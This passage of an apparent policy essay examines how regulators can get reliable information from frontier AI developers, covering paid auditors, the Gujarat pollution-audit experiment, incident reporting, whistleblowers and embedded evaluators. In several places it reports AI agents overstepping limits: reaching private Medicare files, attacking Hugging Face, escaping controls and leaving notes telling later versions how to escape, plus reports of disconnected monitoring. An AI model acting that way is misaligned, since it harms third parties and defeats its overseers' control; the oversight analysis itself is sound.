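The developer can also narrow the question it hires the auditor to answer. An auditor asked whether a developer ran the tests in its own framework can truthfully say yes, even if the tests are too weak to find anything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers that give outsiders confidential access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. An auditor that wants access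 to the next model has a reason not to push too hard on this one. But a developer may also choose a narrow audit because it costs less and exposes fewer secrets, and may return to the same auditor because that auditor already understands its systems.

Evidence from credit ratings suggests that who pays for a rating affects the result. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

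### An audit market in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditors for the plants in the experiment were private firms. A firm's staff visit the plant three times, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and report to the plant and the state pollution regulator.

The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

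Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try something different at 473 plants in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an average audit and leave a small profit.
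3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced and repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. These back-checks showed whether the auditor had reported truthfully.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning those plants' auditors.

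### Reports just under the limit

The limit for suspended dust in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. In the back-checks, only 19% were in that range and 59% were over the limit.

The back-checks would also have clustered under the limit if the bunching had either of two innocent causes: plants cleaning their smoke just enough to pass, or the regulator setting the limit at a level most plants could already meet.

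The pattern held for water as well as air. The table combines all the pollutants, using percentages calculated from the study's estimates.

| Pollution readings | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Just under the limit, according to auditors | 36.7% | 17.9% |
| Just under the limit, according to back-checks | 9.7% | 9.4% |

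Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 28.8% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut that to 5.4%. Even if auditors never failed a reading that should have passed, a reported pass was correct only about 66% of the time under the old rules (55.7/84.5) and about 92% of the time under the new ones.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself across the two years and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules. Better auditors signing up for the new system can't explain this result, because the same firms reported truthfully more often when the plant wasn't their customer.

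Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old rules. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

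The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the plants that cut their pollution were the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's power made up over 70% of the regulator's responses when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% when they found it below 1.5 times the limit.

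An honest audit therefore changed behaviour when the regulator punished what the audit found. In Illinois, where the penalty for a developer's first violation is at most $1 million, better auditing might do much to improve the state's information but less to improve the developer's conduct.

### Which part of the package worked

The separate effects of randomly assigning auditors, paying them a fixed fee and back-checking their work can't be isolated in this experiment, because every plant under the new rules got all three and the sample was too small to test them one by one.

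Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If the pool pays a fixed fee but plants still choose their auditors, plants will look for lenient ones. Back-checks do little while auditors can still win customers with a reputation for leniency. Random assignment fails if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. A sensible regulator would probably accept this economic reasoning, but the experiment didn't test it.

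There is weaker evidence on two of the parts. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, but something else could have changed at the same time. At plants under the old rules, audit firms became more accurate soon after one of their readings was back-checked, perhaps because they realized it could happen again.

The new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but the researchers call these figures tentative, and their estimate of clean-up costs is incomplete. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer.

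### What Illinois requires

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains quite a lot about the auditor.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but whether and how much it pays can't depend on the result. The audit report must name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, explain the method and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

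| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Degrees and a renewable certificate | The same | Demonstrated competence, no state certificate |
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random draw | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed price | The developer, regardless of the result |
| Longest run with one client | Three years | The researchers drew auditors afresh each year | No limit |
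| Check on the auditor's work | Decertification, but little checking | Back-checks of 20% of readings | None specified |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year | None |
| Who sees the report | The plant and the regulator | The same | The public and the state, with redactions |

Illinois's rules for choosing, paying and checking auditors are much closer to the system that failed in Gujarat than to the one that worked. The Act bans paying an auditor for particular results, but a developer unhappy with this year's report can hire another firm next year. In the earlier example, losing the client would have cost the auditor $3.6 million. The Act sets civil penalties for developers but none for an auditor that signs a false report.

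Publishing audits improves on Gujarat's system because a named auditor who clears a developer shortly before a disaster will find it hard to get work again. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in markets with few firms, but say recent American history shows it isn't enough without oversight. Redactions weaken this check further, because the developer makes them and the state, like the public, normally gets the redacted version.

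The audit also covers only the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. The duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so an auditor could find full compliance at a developer that had kept an incident from the state.

### California and the White House

California has taken a voluntary route. Its governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). According to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, the law takes effect on 1 January and sets up "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. A state agency will oversee requirements that these organizations have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. Under an earlier version of the bill, analysed by a California Assembly committee, the agency itself would have designated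 the organizations, and they could have checked a system against either state law or an advanced safety standard.

Assessors' incentives will depend largely on how California ends up defining independence. If it means only that the assessor owns no shares in the developer, assessors will still have a reason to be lenient, because they want to be hired again. The scheme is also voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay out, and those that take part may be the ones with the fewest problems.

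On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. No court can enforce it. The Illinois law lets developers comply through equivalent federal rules, but only if those rules require independent audits at least as strict as its own. The accord seems unlikely to qualify because companies can withdraw from it.

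### Bringing the Gujarat rules to AI

The Illinois Act already charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering it, and the legislature could add the auditors' fees to that charge. The state could then draw an auditor by lot from a list of qualified firms. Each assignment would have to last several years, because an auditor needs far longer to learn how a developer works than to locate a factory's chimney. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assignments of several years for financial auditors, who need time to get to know a client's books.

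Back-checks are harder to copy. With five large developers, checking 20% of audits would mean checking one a year, so rechecking a few findings from every audit would make more sense. The larger difficulty is that two honest auditors might disagree about whether a developer "substantially complied", whereas a second person can remeasure the dust in a chimney. Back-checkers could start with plain facts, such as whether, before releasing a model, the developer finished the tests it had promised in its framework.

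The state could also test the auditor by planting a problem. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract, devised by Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the worker reports it. With the developer's cooperation, the state might remove a safety approval from the files and see whether the auditor notices. The developer would have to keep the test secret, which it may not do if it wants a lenient auditor.

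### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed proposal for what AI auditors should do. Some of its contributors work for organizations that already test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain if auditing grew.

Its main idea is to label each audit with one of four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence the audit deserves.

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI.
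- Level 2 gives the auditor more confidential information, takes less on the company's word and looks at risks across the whole company. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- Levels 3 and 4 take still less for granted. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect the findings. Neither level is feasible yet.

The proposal lists the additional access that deeper audits need: the model's internal workings, its training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. The most sensitive material might go only to a few auditors, who would read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

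The levels deal well with narrow scope, because a reader can see that a level 1 audit left much unexamined. They do less about a friendly auditor, because they describe what the auditor could see, not how willing the auditor was to report it. To address this, Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. They are less definite about payment, and say only that alternatives to the company paying need urgent exploration. Judging by Gujarat, a legislature should settle the question of payment first.

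### Experts who own shares

Many of the people who could audit a frontier developer have worked for one, and developers commonly pay their staff partly in shares. At OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, a former employee who still owned a millionth of the company would have shares worth $1.25 million, and would lose $25,000 if a critical audit lowered the valuation by 2%. An early employee with a hundred times as many shares would lose $2.5 million. An auditor's disclosure of shares in a developer is therefore much more useful if it includes the amount.

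The Illinois ban applies to the audit firm. If one of the firm's staff owns shares in the developer, the Act clearly requires the report to disclose the conflict, but it is less clear whether the ban covers those shares. The ban also does not cover shares in a competitor, so an auditor with a stake in Anthropic could profit from a harsh report on OpenAI.

Strict rules would shrink the already small pool of qualified auditors. Suppose 200 people have the right skills and 120 of them worked for a developer in the past two years. A two-year waiting period for all audits would leave 80. If the waiting period applied only to audits of a person's former employer, and the 120 came equally from four developers, 170 people could still work on any given audit. The narrower rule keeps more skilled people eligible, but some may be less independent because someone who has left one developer may still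 hope for a job at another. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that audit firms combine their staff for a single audit, which would help a firm whose only biosecurity expert has a conflict of interest.

### Paying private regulators

In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a bigger change, which they called regulatory markets. A government would set safety targets and license private regulators to make sure companies met them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which could have the power to impose fines or revoke licences. The regulators would compete for clients, which is supposed to make them better at spotting danger.

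Gujarat shows another effect of competition for clients. The government would have to give private regulators a reason to do good work rather than just be popular with clients, and the obvious way is to pay them for each unsafe company they catch.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models that payment and finds that it fails. In the model, each regulator decides whether to spend money on good methods for detecting unsafe companies. The companies see this choice, then decide how safe to be. Skipping safety makes a company faster and more likely to win the market, but it risks a disaster. Good detection makes skipping safety less attractive. If two competing companies are both unsafe and a regulator detects each of them 80% of the time, their expected winnings fall by 0.8², or 64%.

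A simplified version shows how the bounty fails. Suppose good methods cost a regulator 1 unit per company and the government pays a bounty of 3 units. Suppose also that companies behave safely only under a regulator with good methods, and that a careless regulator detects nothing.

| Government pays 3 units | Careful regulator earns | Careless regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| For each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
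| Always, unless the regulator missed an unsafe company | 2 | 0 |

A bounty for catching unsafe companies fails where careful regulation does the most good. A careful regulator deters its companies from being unsafe, so it catches nobody and can't recover its costs. Under a bounty, it would do better to be careless. The bounty would work if companies ignored the regulator and stayed unsafe, because an 80% detection rate would then earn the regulator 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4.

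The second row is what Bova and colleagues recommend, under the name "vigilant incentives". The difficulty is that the government has to find out about the misses. If it discovers a share d of them, the careless regulator earns 3(1 − d) on average, and being careful pays only if d is above one-third. For a general payment g, the condition is

g × d > 1

so a government that discovers only a fifth of the misses would have to pay more than five times the cost of good methods. Back-checks would raise d. Gujarat's accuracy pay followed a similar principle, since an auditor could earn the top rate at a clean plant by correctly reporting that it was clean.

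In the model, large payments can produce regulators who slow companies down when the real danger is small. Bova and colleagues advise against overly generous payments unless a disaster would greatly harm outsiders. They still find that a regulatory market balances these risks better than direct government regulation when nobody knows how dangerous the technology is.

The model assumes that companies can see how good their regulator is, and that regulators and companies gradually copy whatever earns the most. It also matches companies with regulators instead of letting them choose, which leaves out the problem that ruined the Gujarat market. If companies could choose, the unsafe ones would look for careless regulators. A government that tried this system would probably need to assign regulators to companies as well as pay them properly.

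### Cost, secrecy and unearned trust

Developers can object that audits are expensive. If a thorough audit cost $5 million, it would take 1% of the revenue of a company that had just passed the $500 million threshold, but about 0.01% of OpenAI's. A fixed charge per audit would burden the smallest companies in scope most, which a central pool could fix by charging in proportion to revenue. Specialists are scarcer than money, and one who spends three months auditing a developer can't use that time to make its models safer.

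Confidentiality is a more serious objection, because an auditor's notes could help a thief steal a model or a terrorist misuse one. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. Illinois lets developers require auditors to read documents on the premises and bar them from copying the documents, keeping them or taking notes. But these precautions could make back-checks impossible, because a second auditor can't review notes that the first was not allowed to take. A better rule would let auditors take full notes and keep them in a locked room at the developer's offices, where a back-checker could read them.

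An audit can also make people trust a company that hasn't earned their trust. A report that a developer "substantially complied" means that the developer largely kept its own promises and followed the Act's paperwork rules, but many readers will take it to mean that the model is safe. A weak audit could be worse than none if it makes customers and officials less careful.

This didn't happen in Gujarat because the regulator thought so little of the audits that it barely read them. As a result, the old system mostly wasted the plants' money. Illinois officials may be more trusting, since they will have no back-checks to show how often the reports are wrong.

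Assurance levels are the main reply to this objection, and they would help readers who know what the levels mean. For everyone else, a legislature could require the first page of each report to state in plain words what the auditor did not examine. Under the current Illinois law, the auditor would often have to state there that it did not examine the model itself.

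## Getting information from inside the company

A yearly audit covers a developer's past conduct, and officials learn only what the auditor puts in the report. Officials can also make developers report incidents, protect employees who report problems, demand documents, test models themselves, or place people inside the company. These methods reduce the information asymmetry more directly, but the developer keeps some control over what officials learn from each one.

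### Why a duty to report can discourage looking

A developer can report only the incidents it knows about. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so it may never start for a developer that doesn't look for them. A developer that monitors its models closely will have more to report than a careless competitor, so it may look more dangerous.

Suppose there is an even chance each year that one of a developer's models breaks into another company's computers. Monitoring that would always catch this costs $500,000 a year. If the developer doesn't report a break-in, there is a 20% chance that outsiders trace it, and the fine is then $20 million. Not looking costs the developer an average of

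0.5 × 0.2 × $20 million = $2 million

a year. If reported break-ins carry the same fine, looking and reporting costs $10.5 million.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how a regulator can encourage self-reporting by charging a lower penalty to those who report. If a developer knows about a break-in and keeps quiet, it faces a 20% chance of a $20 million penalty, so it expects to pay $4 million. If the regulator charges self-reporters $3.9 million, the developer does slightly better by reporting. It still has nearly as much reason to prevent break-ins, because each one costs it almost as much, and the regulator saves the cost of an investigation.

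The self-reporting model assumes that offenders know what they have done, but a developer may not know that its systems have been broken into. A penalty reduction that persuades it to report a known break-in may be too small to persuade it to look for one.

| Fine if outsiders find the break-in | Fine if the developer reports it | Yearly cost of not looking | Yearly cost of looking and hiding | Yearly cost of looking and reporting |
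|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $20 million | $2 million | $2.5 million | $10.5 million |
| $20 million | $3.9 million | $2 million | $2.5 million | $2.45 million |
| $20 million | $2.5 million | $2 million | $2.5 million | $1.75 million |
| $30 million | $4.5 million | $3 million | $3.5 million | $2.75 million |

If the regulator fines self-reporters $3.9 million, a developer that finds a break-in saves money by reporting it, but it would save more by not looking for break-ins at all. Monitoring costs $1 million for each break-in it finds, so it is worthwhile only if the fine for self-reporters is less than $3 million. A fine that low gives the developer less reason to prevent break-ins. The regulator can solve this by raising the fine for unreported break-ins to $30 million, because it can then fine self-reporters $4.5 million and still make monitoring worthwhile.

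The American state fines are too small to make monitoring worthwhile. With a maximum fine of $1 million and the same 20% chance of discovery, a developer that didn't monitor its models would expect to pay $100,000 a year in fines. Monitoring would cost more than it saved, even if developers that reported themselves paid no fine. Developers have other reasons to monitor their models, such as fixing a fault before customers find it. A legislature could also require monitoring and penalize developers that don't do it.

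Some evidence suggests that both the threat of enforcement and reduced penalties encourage self-reporting. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, studied a US programme that reduces penalties for companies that report their own environmental violations. Facilities were more likely to report if they had recently faced enforcement, and if the law gave self-reporters immunity.

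American pilots send reports of near misses, including their own mistakes, to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Removing names would protect AI developers less, because there are so few that an expert could often guess which one a report was about.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into private files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to The News International's *Australia promises changes to criminal law with AI addition*, OpenAI said it learned of this only in August, that the access was unintentional and that its review found no evidence the agent had reached patient records. OpenAI reported the case to the Australian government on 10 September.

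The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent its message to a generic inbox that staff check only once a day. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, then took four days to investigate and tell the country's cyber intelligence agency. It also reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice.

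A strict deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI reported the access between 10 and 40 days after discovering it, depending on when in August that was. A 72-hour limit like New York's would have cut that to three days, while California's 15-day limit would have mattered only if OpenAI discovered the access before 26 August. Neither limit would have affected the weeks between June and August, when OpenAI didn't know about the access.

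California's law probably wouldn't have required a report on the Medicare case. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers certain deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Medicare case injured nobody, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called its direct implications minor. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still has work to do, including getting the government enough information about serious incidents.

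The dates come mostly from OpenAI and the government, and they don't show why OpenAI waited. The government called the disclosure inadequate. OpenAI may have needed some weeks to work out what its agent had done, but it could have sent a short warning before finishing its investigation.

### What Australia announced

On 10 November the Australian government said it would legislate for developers of the most advanced models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the announcement, lists six duties. Developers would have to:

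- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The AI Safety Institute, a government body, would carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. That would go beyond the European and American laws, none of which makes outside testing of a model routine. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects legislation in early 2027. The government has not yet set a scope threshold, defined an incident, or specified the size of the penalties.

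The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare case, without publishing the review. Recommendation 3, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to consider requiring reports of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" within a set time. This is much broader than California's definition because it doesn't depend on anyone getting hurt.

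Recommendation 4 is to explore protections for companies that disclose incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Australia already has "limited use" rules for cyber incidents, which restrict how the authorities can use what a company tells them. Unlike Kaplow and Shavell's discount, these rules still allow the authorities to seek the full penalty if they find the evidence elsewhere. A developer that expects the authorities to find the evidence anyway therefore gains little from disclosing under such a rule.

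Another recommendation could discourage reporting. It asks officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a developer whose model does harm after the developer failed to take reasonable steps to stop it. A company that reported an incident would then be giving prosecutors a starting point. But the offence could also encourage monitoring if courts treated it as one of the reasonable steps, because a developer that didn't monitor its model would have a weak defence. Parliament would need to draft the offence and the protections together.

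Even under a broad law, the developer would be the first to judge whether an event was an incident. A regulator could ask for a simple log of the events the developer decided not to report, and examine a sample of them.

### Employees who speak up

Employees can tell a regulator about incidents that management has not reported. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

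An earlier version of the bill would also have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

The narrow definition could exclude useful witnesses. An engineer who maintains a company's computer logs might notice that someone has switched off a monitoring system, even if the engineer's job doesn't involve safety. This example is realistic. In a letter to OpenAI published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), 15 state attorneys general quote press reports that earlier tests of OpenAI's models had found cases of disconnected monitoring.

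The engineer would still have some protection, because California's general labour law covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. The gap matters most for contractors, and for employees who see a serious danger that breaks no rule. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists either, yet much of what the attorneys general knew about OpenAI's testing came from people who had talked to Reuters.

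Whistleblower protection is wider in the EU. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and in some circumstances protects people who go public.

The best evidence on how much employees reveal comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the financial regulator 7%. In health care, where a whistleblower can often collect a share of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

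SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, and an AI employee who owns shares in the company could lose a lot of money by speaking up. But a reward might attract weak or malicious claims, and the Attorney General would need technical staff to separate those from the serious ones.

### Demanding documents and testing models

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance, without waiting for a developer or an employee to come forward. Article 92 allows it to test a model when the documents are not enough, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its panel of scientists. It can use the model's ordinary interface or ask for deeper access, including source code, and it can appoint outside experts. Article 93 allows it to request corrective measures, up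 to withdrawing a model from the market.

A developer that gives an incomplete or misleading answer, or refuses access, risks the Act's maximum fine, which is far larger than the American ones. But the Commission has to know what to ask for, because a developer can answer every question accurately without volunteering the most important fact.

The Commission sent its first information requests in August 2026. It does not appear to have published any findings from them or announced a test of a model under Article 92, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much information the developers provided.

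Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that documents can also leave out the decisions behind a result. Her example is how OpenAI scored GPT-6 Astra's refusals in a test of its abilities. A model that completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40 has a success rate of 30% if refusals count as failures, 50% if the testers leave them out, and 70% if they count as successes. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which is the cautious choice, and disclosed it. But another developer could report 30% for an identical model, and a regulator comparing the two figures would think the other developer's model was much safer.

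She proposes that the Commission's AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers have to make such judgements. Each developer would state what it decided at each point and why. The office could then see which companies were outliers without imposing one answer on all. The risk is that lawyers would soon write the same cautious paragraph for every entry. Boilerplate would be harder to use if the office asked for numbers, such as the success rate under each way of counting refusals.

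American states have mostly had to rely on older powers. The 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August 2026, about three weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. None of their states has one of the new AI safety laws, and they cited possible breaches of consumer-protection and privacy law. They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including internal reviews of the attack, staff complaints about testing safeguards, and notes in which an agent apparently told later versions of itself how to escape OpenAI's controls.

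The letter made it riskier for OpenAI to delete this material, because a court can punish a company that destroys evidence after such a warning. But it didn't ask OpenAI to hand any of it over, so by itself it gave the states no new information. California's later subpoena goes further, since a company must normally comply with a subpoena or challenge it in court. Neither the letter nor the subpoena prevents employees from writing less down in future.

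The attorneys general also told OpenAI to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that the testing was safe. They had good reason to worry about tests escaping onto the internet. But a long halt would leave OpenAI and the states knowing less about what the models can do, so securing the tests quickly would be a better remedy.

According to the Iowa Attorney General's Office, OpenAI didn't know that its agent had escaped until after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. Before then, a regulator could not have learned of the escape by demanding documents from OpenAI. In such cases the regulator needs the developer to monitor its own systems better or the victims to report what happened.

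### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. They can see things that are rarely written down, such as how long testers really spent on a test or whether a launch date cut their work short. Having an evaluator there every week also makes it harder for the developer to prepare a special version of the model for an inspection.

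In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Neither company appears to have published an embedded evaluator's findings, so the evidence for this design in AI is mainly promises.

Access that a company grants voluntarily can also be uneven. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic had withheld pre-release access to its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK AI Security Institute only days before Amodei made his commitment. She accepts that the company may have made both decisions in good faith. Still, an evaluator who depends on the developer's goodwill may not get access to the model it most needs to test.

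How much a regulator learns depends on the terms of the arrangement. If the developer picks the evaluators, pays them and approves what they publish, the evaluators resemble the hired auditors in Gujarat, whose incentives proved poor. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside developers instead. These officials could report directly to the Commission, although the developer could still hold sensitive conversations without them.

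#### Coming to share the company's view

People who work beside a company's staff every day may begin to see problems as the company does. They hear its reasons first, rely on its employees for help, and may hope to work there later. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. It can happen without bribery or bad intentions.

Examiners who work inside a company may come to defer to it, a risk seen in bank supervision, where examiners have long worked inside the largest American banks. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to find out what its supervisors had missed. In his 2009 report, staff described colleagues who deferred too much to the banks, and one said that capture had set in within three weeks. These are recollections from interviews, so they show that insiders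 recognized the problem but not how much it affected decisions.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) measured leniency more directly, by comparing how federal and state supervisors rated the same bank when they took turns examining it, as they do for many American banks. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. The paper linked the states' leniency mainly to concern for the local economy and partly to smaller resources, and found no support for the idea that supervisors were hoping for jobs at the banks. A government that wants AI developers to build data centres and pay taxes in its territory could feel a similar pressure. Australia is one example, since OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre near Sydney.

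AI regulators could rotate the evaluators they place inside companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with its resident inspectors at power plants, who normally move after seven years at most. AI evaluators would probably need shorter postings, because companies change quickly and close working relationships form within months. But each new evaluator needs time to learn the developer's systems. If that takes six months, it takes up a quarter of a two-year posting and half of a one-year posting. Staggering the postings would mean that a new evaluator always works with an experienced one.

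The safeguards for hired auditors would help here too, including pay from the regulator, back-checks and a waiting period before taking a job with the developer. The regulator should also decide whether the evaluators' postings continue, and the evaluators could report to a supervisor who has never worked at the company. Each evaluator should be able to record a disagreement in writing and send it to the regulator without the developer's approval, because concerns may otherwise be raised only in informal conversation.

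Even independent evaluators might miss a good deal. The attorneys general cite reports that OpenAI ran several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the volume of data. A few outsiders who only watched the employees work would do no better. They would need permission to search the logs themselves and software to help them do it.

### Inspectors who know where to look

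More information is useful only if the regulator can tell which parts of it matter. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested this with the same pollution regulator in Gujarat that took part in the audit experiment. The researchers roughly doubled the inspection rate at a random half of the plants. They assigned the extra visits at random so inspectors couldn't choose where to go.

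Plants that received extra inspections complied only slightly more than the others, even though inspectors visited them far more often. The regulator reserved its severe penalties for extreme polluters, and most of the random visits went to other plants. A plant slightly above the limit could receive another visit and another warning letter without facing a serious penalty.

The researchers then built a statistical model of how inspectors chose plants when free to do so. They estimated that these inspections cut pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones, because inspectors targeted the plants they suspected of polluting most. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the disappointing result of the extra visits comes from the experiment. The inspectors had poor information, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would have reduced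 pollution further.

Letting inspectors choose where to look is risky because they can deliberately avoid finding violations. In Gujarat, the benefit of using the inspectors' knowledge seems to have outweighed this risk. A regulator with captured or corrupt staff might do better with random visits.

Because there are only a handful of large developers, AI agencies need judgement less for choosing among companies than for choosing which models, tests and documents to examine. Suppose that a thorough examination of one model takes three specialists two months. An agency with five specialists could examine at most ten models a year, while five developers might release 30 between them. An agency that can't tell which ten deserve attention will examine the wrong ones, or the ones that the developers suggest.

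This is compatible with the case for unannounced audits, because an agency could pick the dates at random and let its specialists decide on the day what to examine. They might pick the test whose result changed most since the last model, or one that an anonymous employee had complained about.

Small agencies can share some staff. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* describes an agreement under which the two countries' AI institutes will work together on testing and may exchange staff. Borrowing experts from the developers would be quicker but would bring back the risk of capture. The chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people who test models and investigate incidents were in the plan. The society has asked the government to set capability requirements for them.

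An agency that can afford only a few specialists at first should probably have them read incident reports and choose what to investigate, and should hire outside testers for particular jobs. Gujarat's inspectors did better than chance at choosing where to look. That choice is also the task a regulator should be least willing to leave to the companies it oversees.
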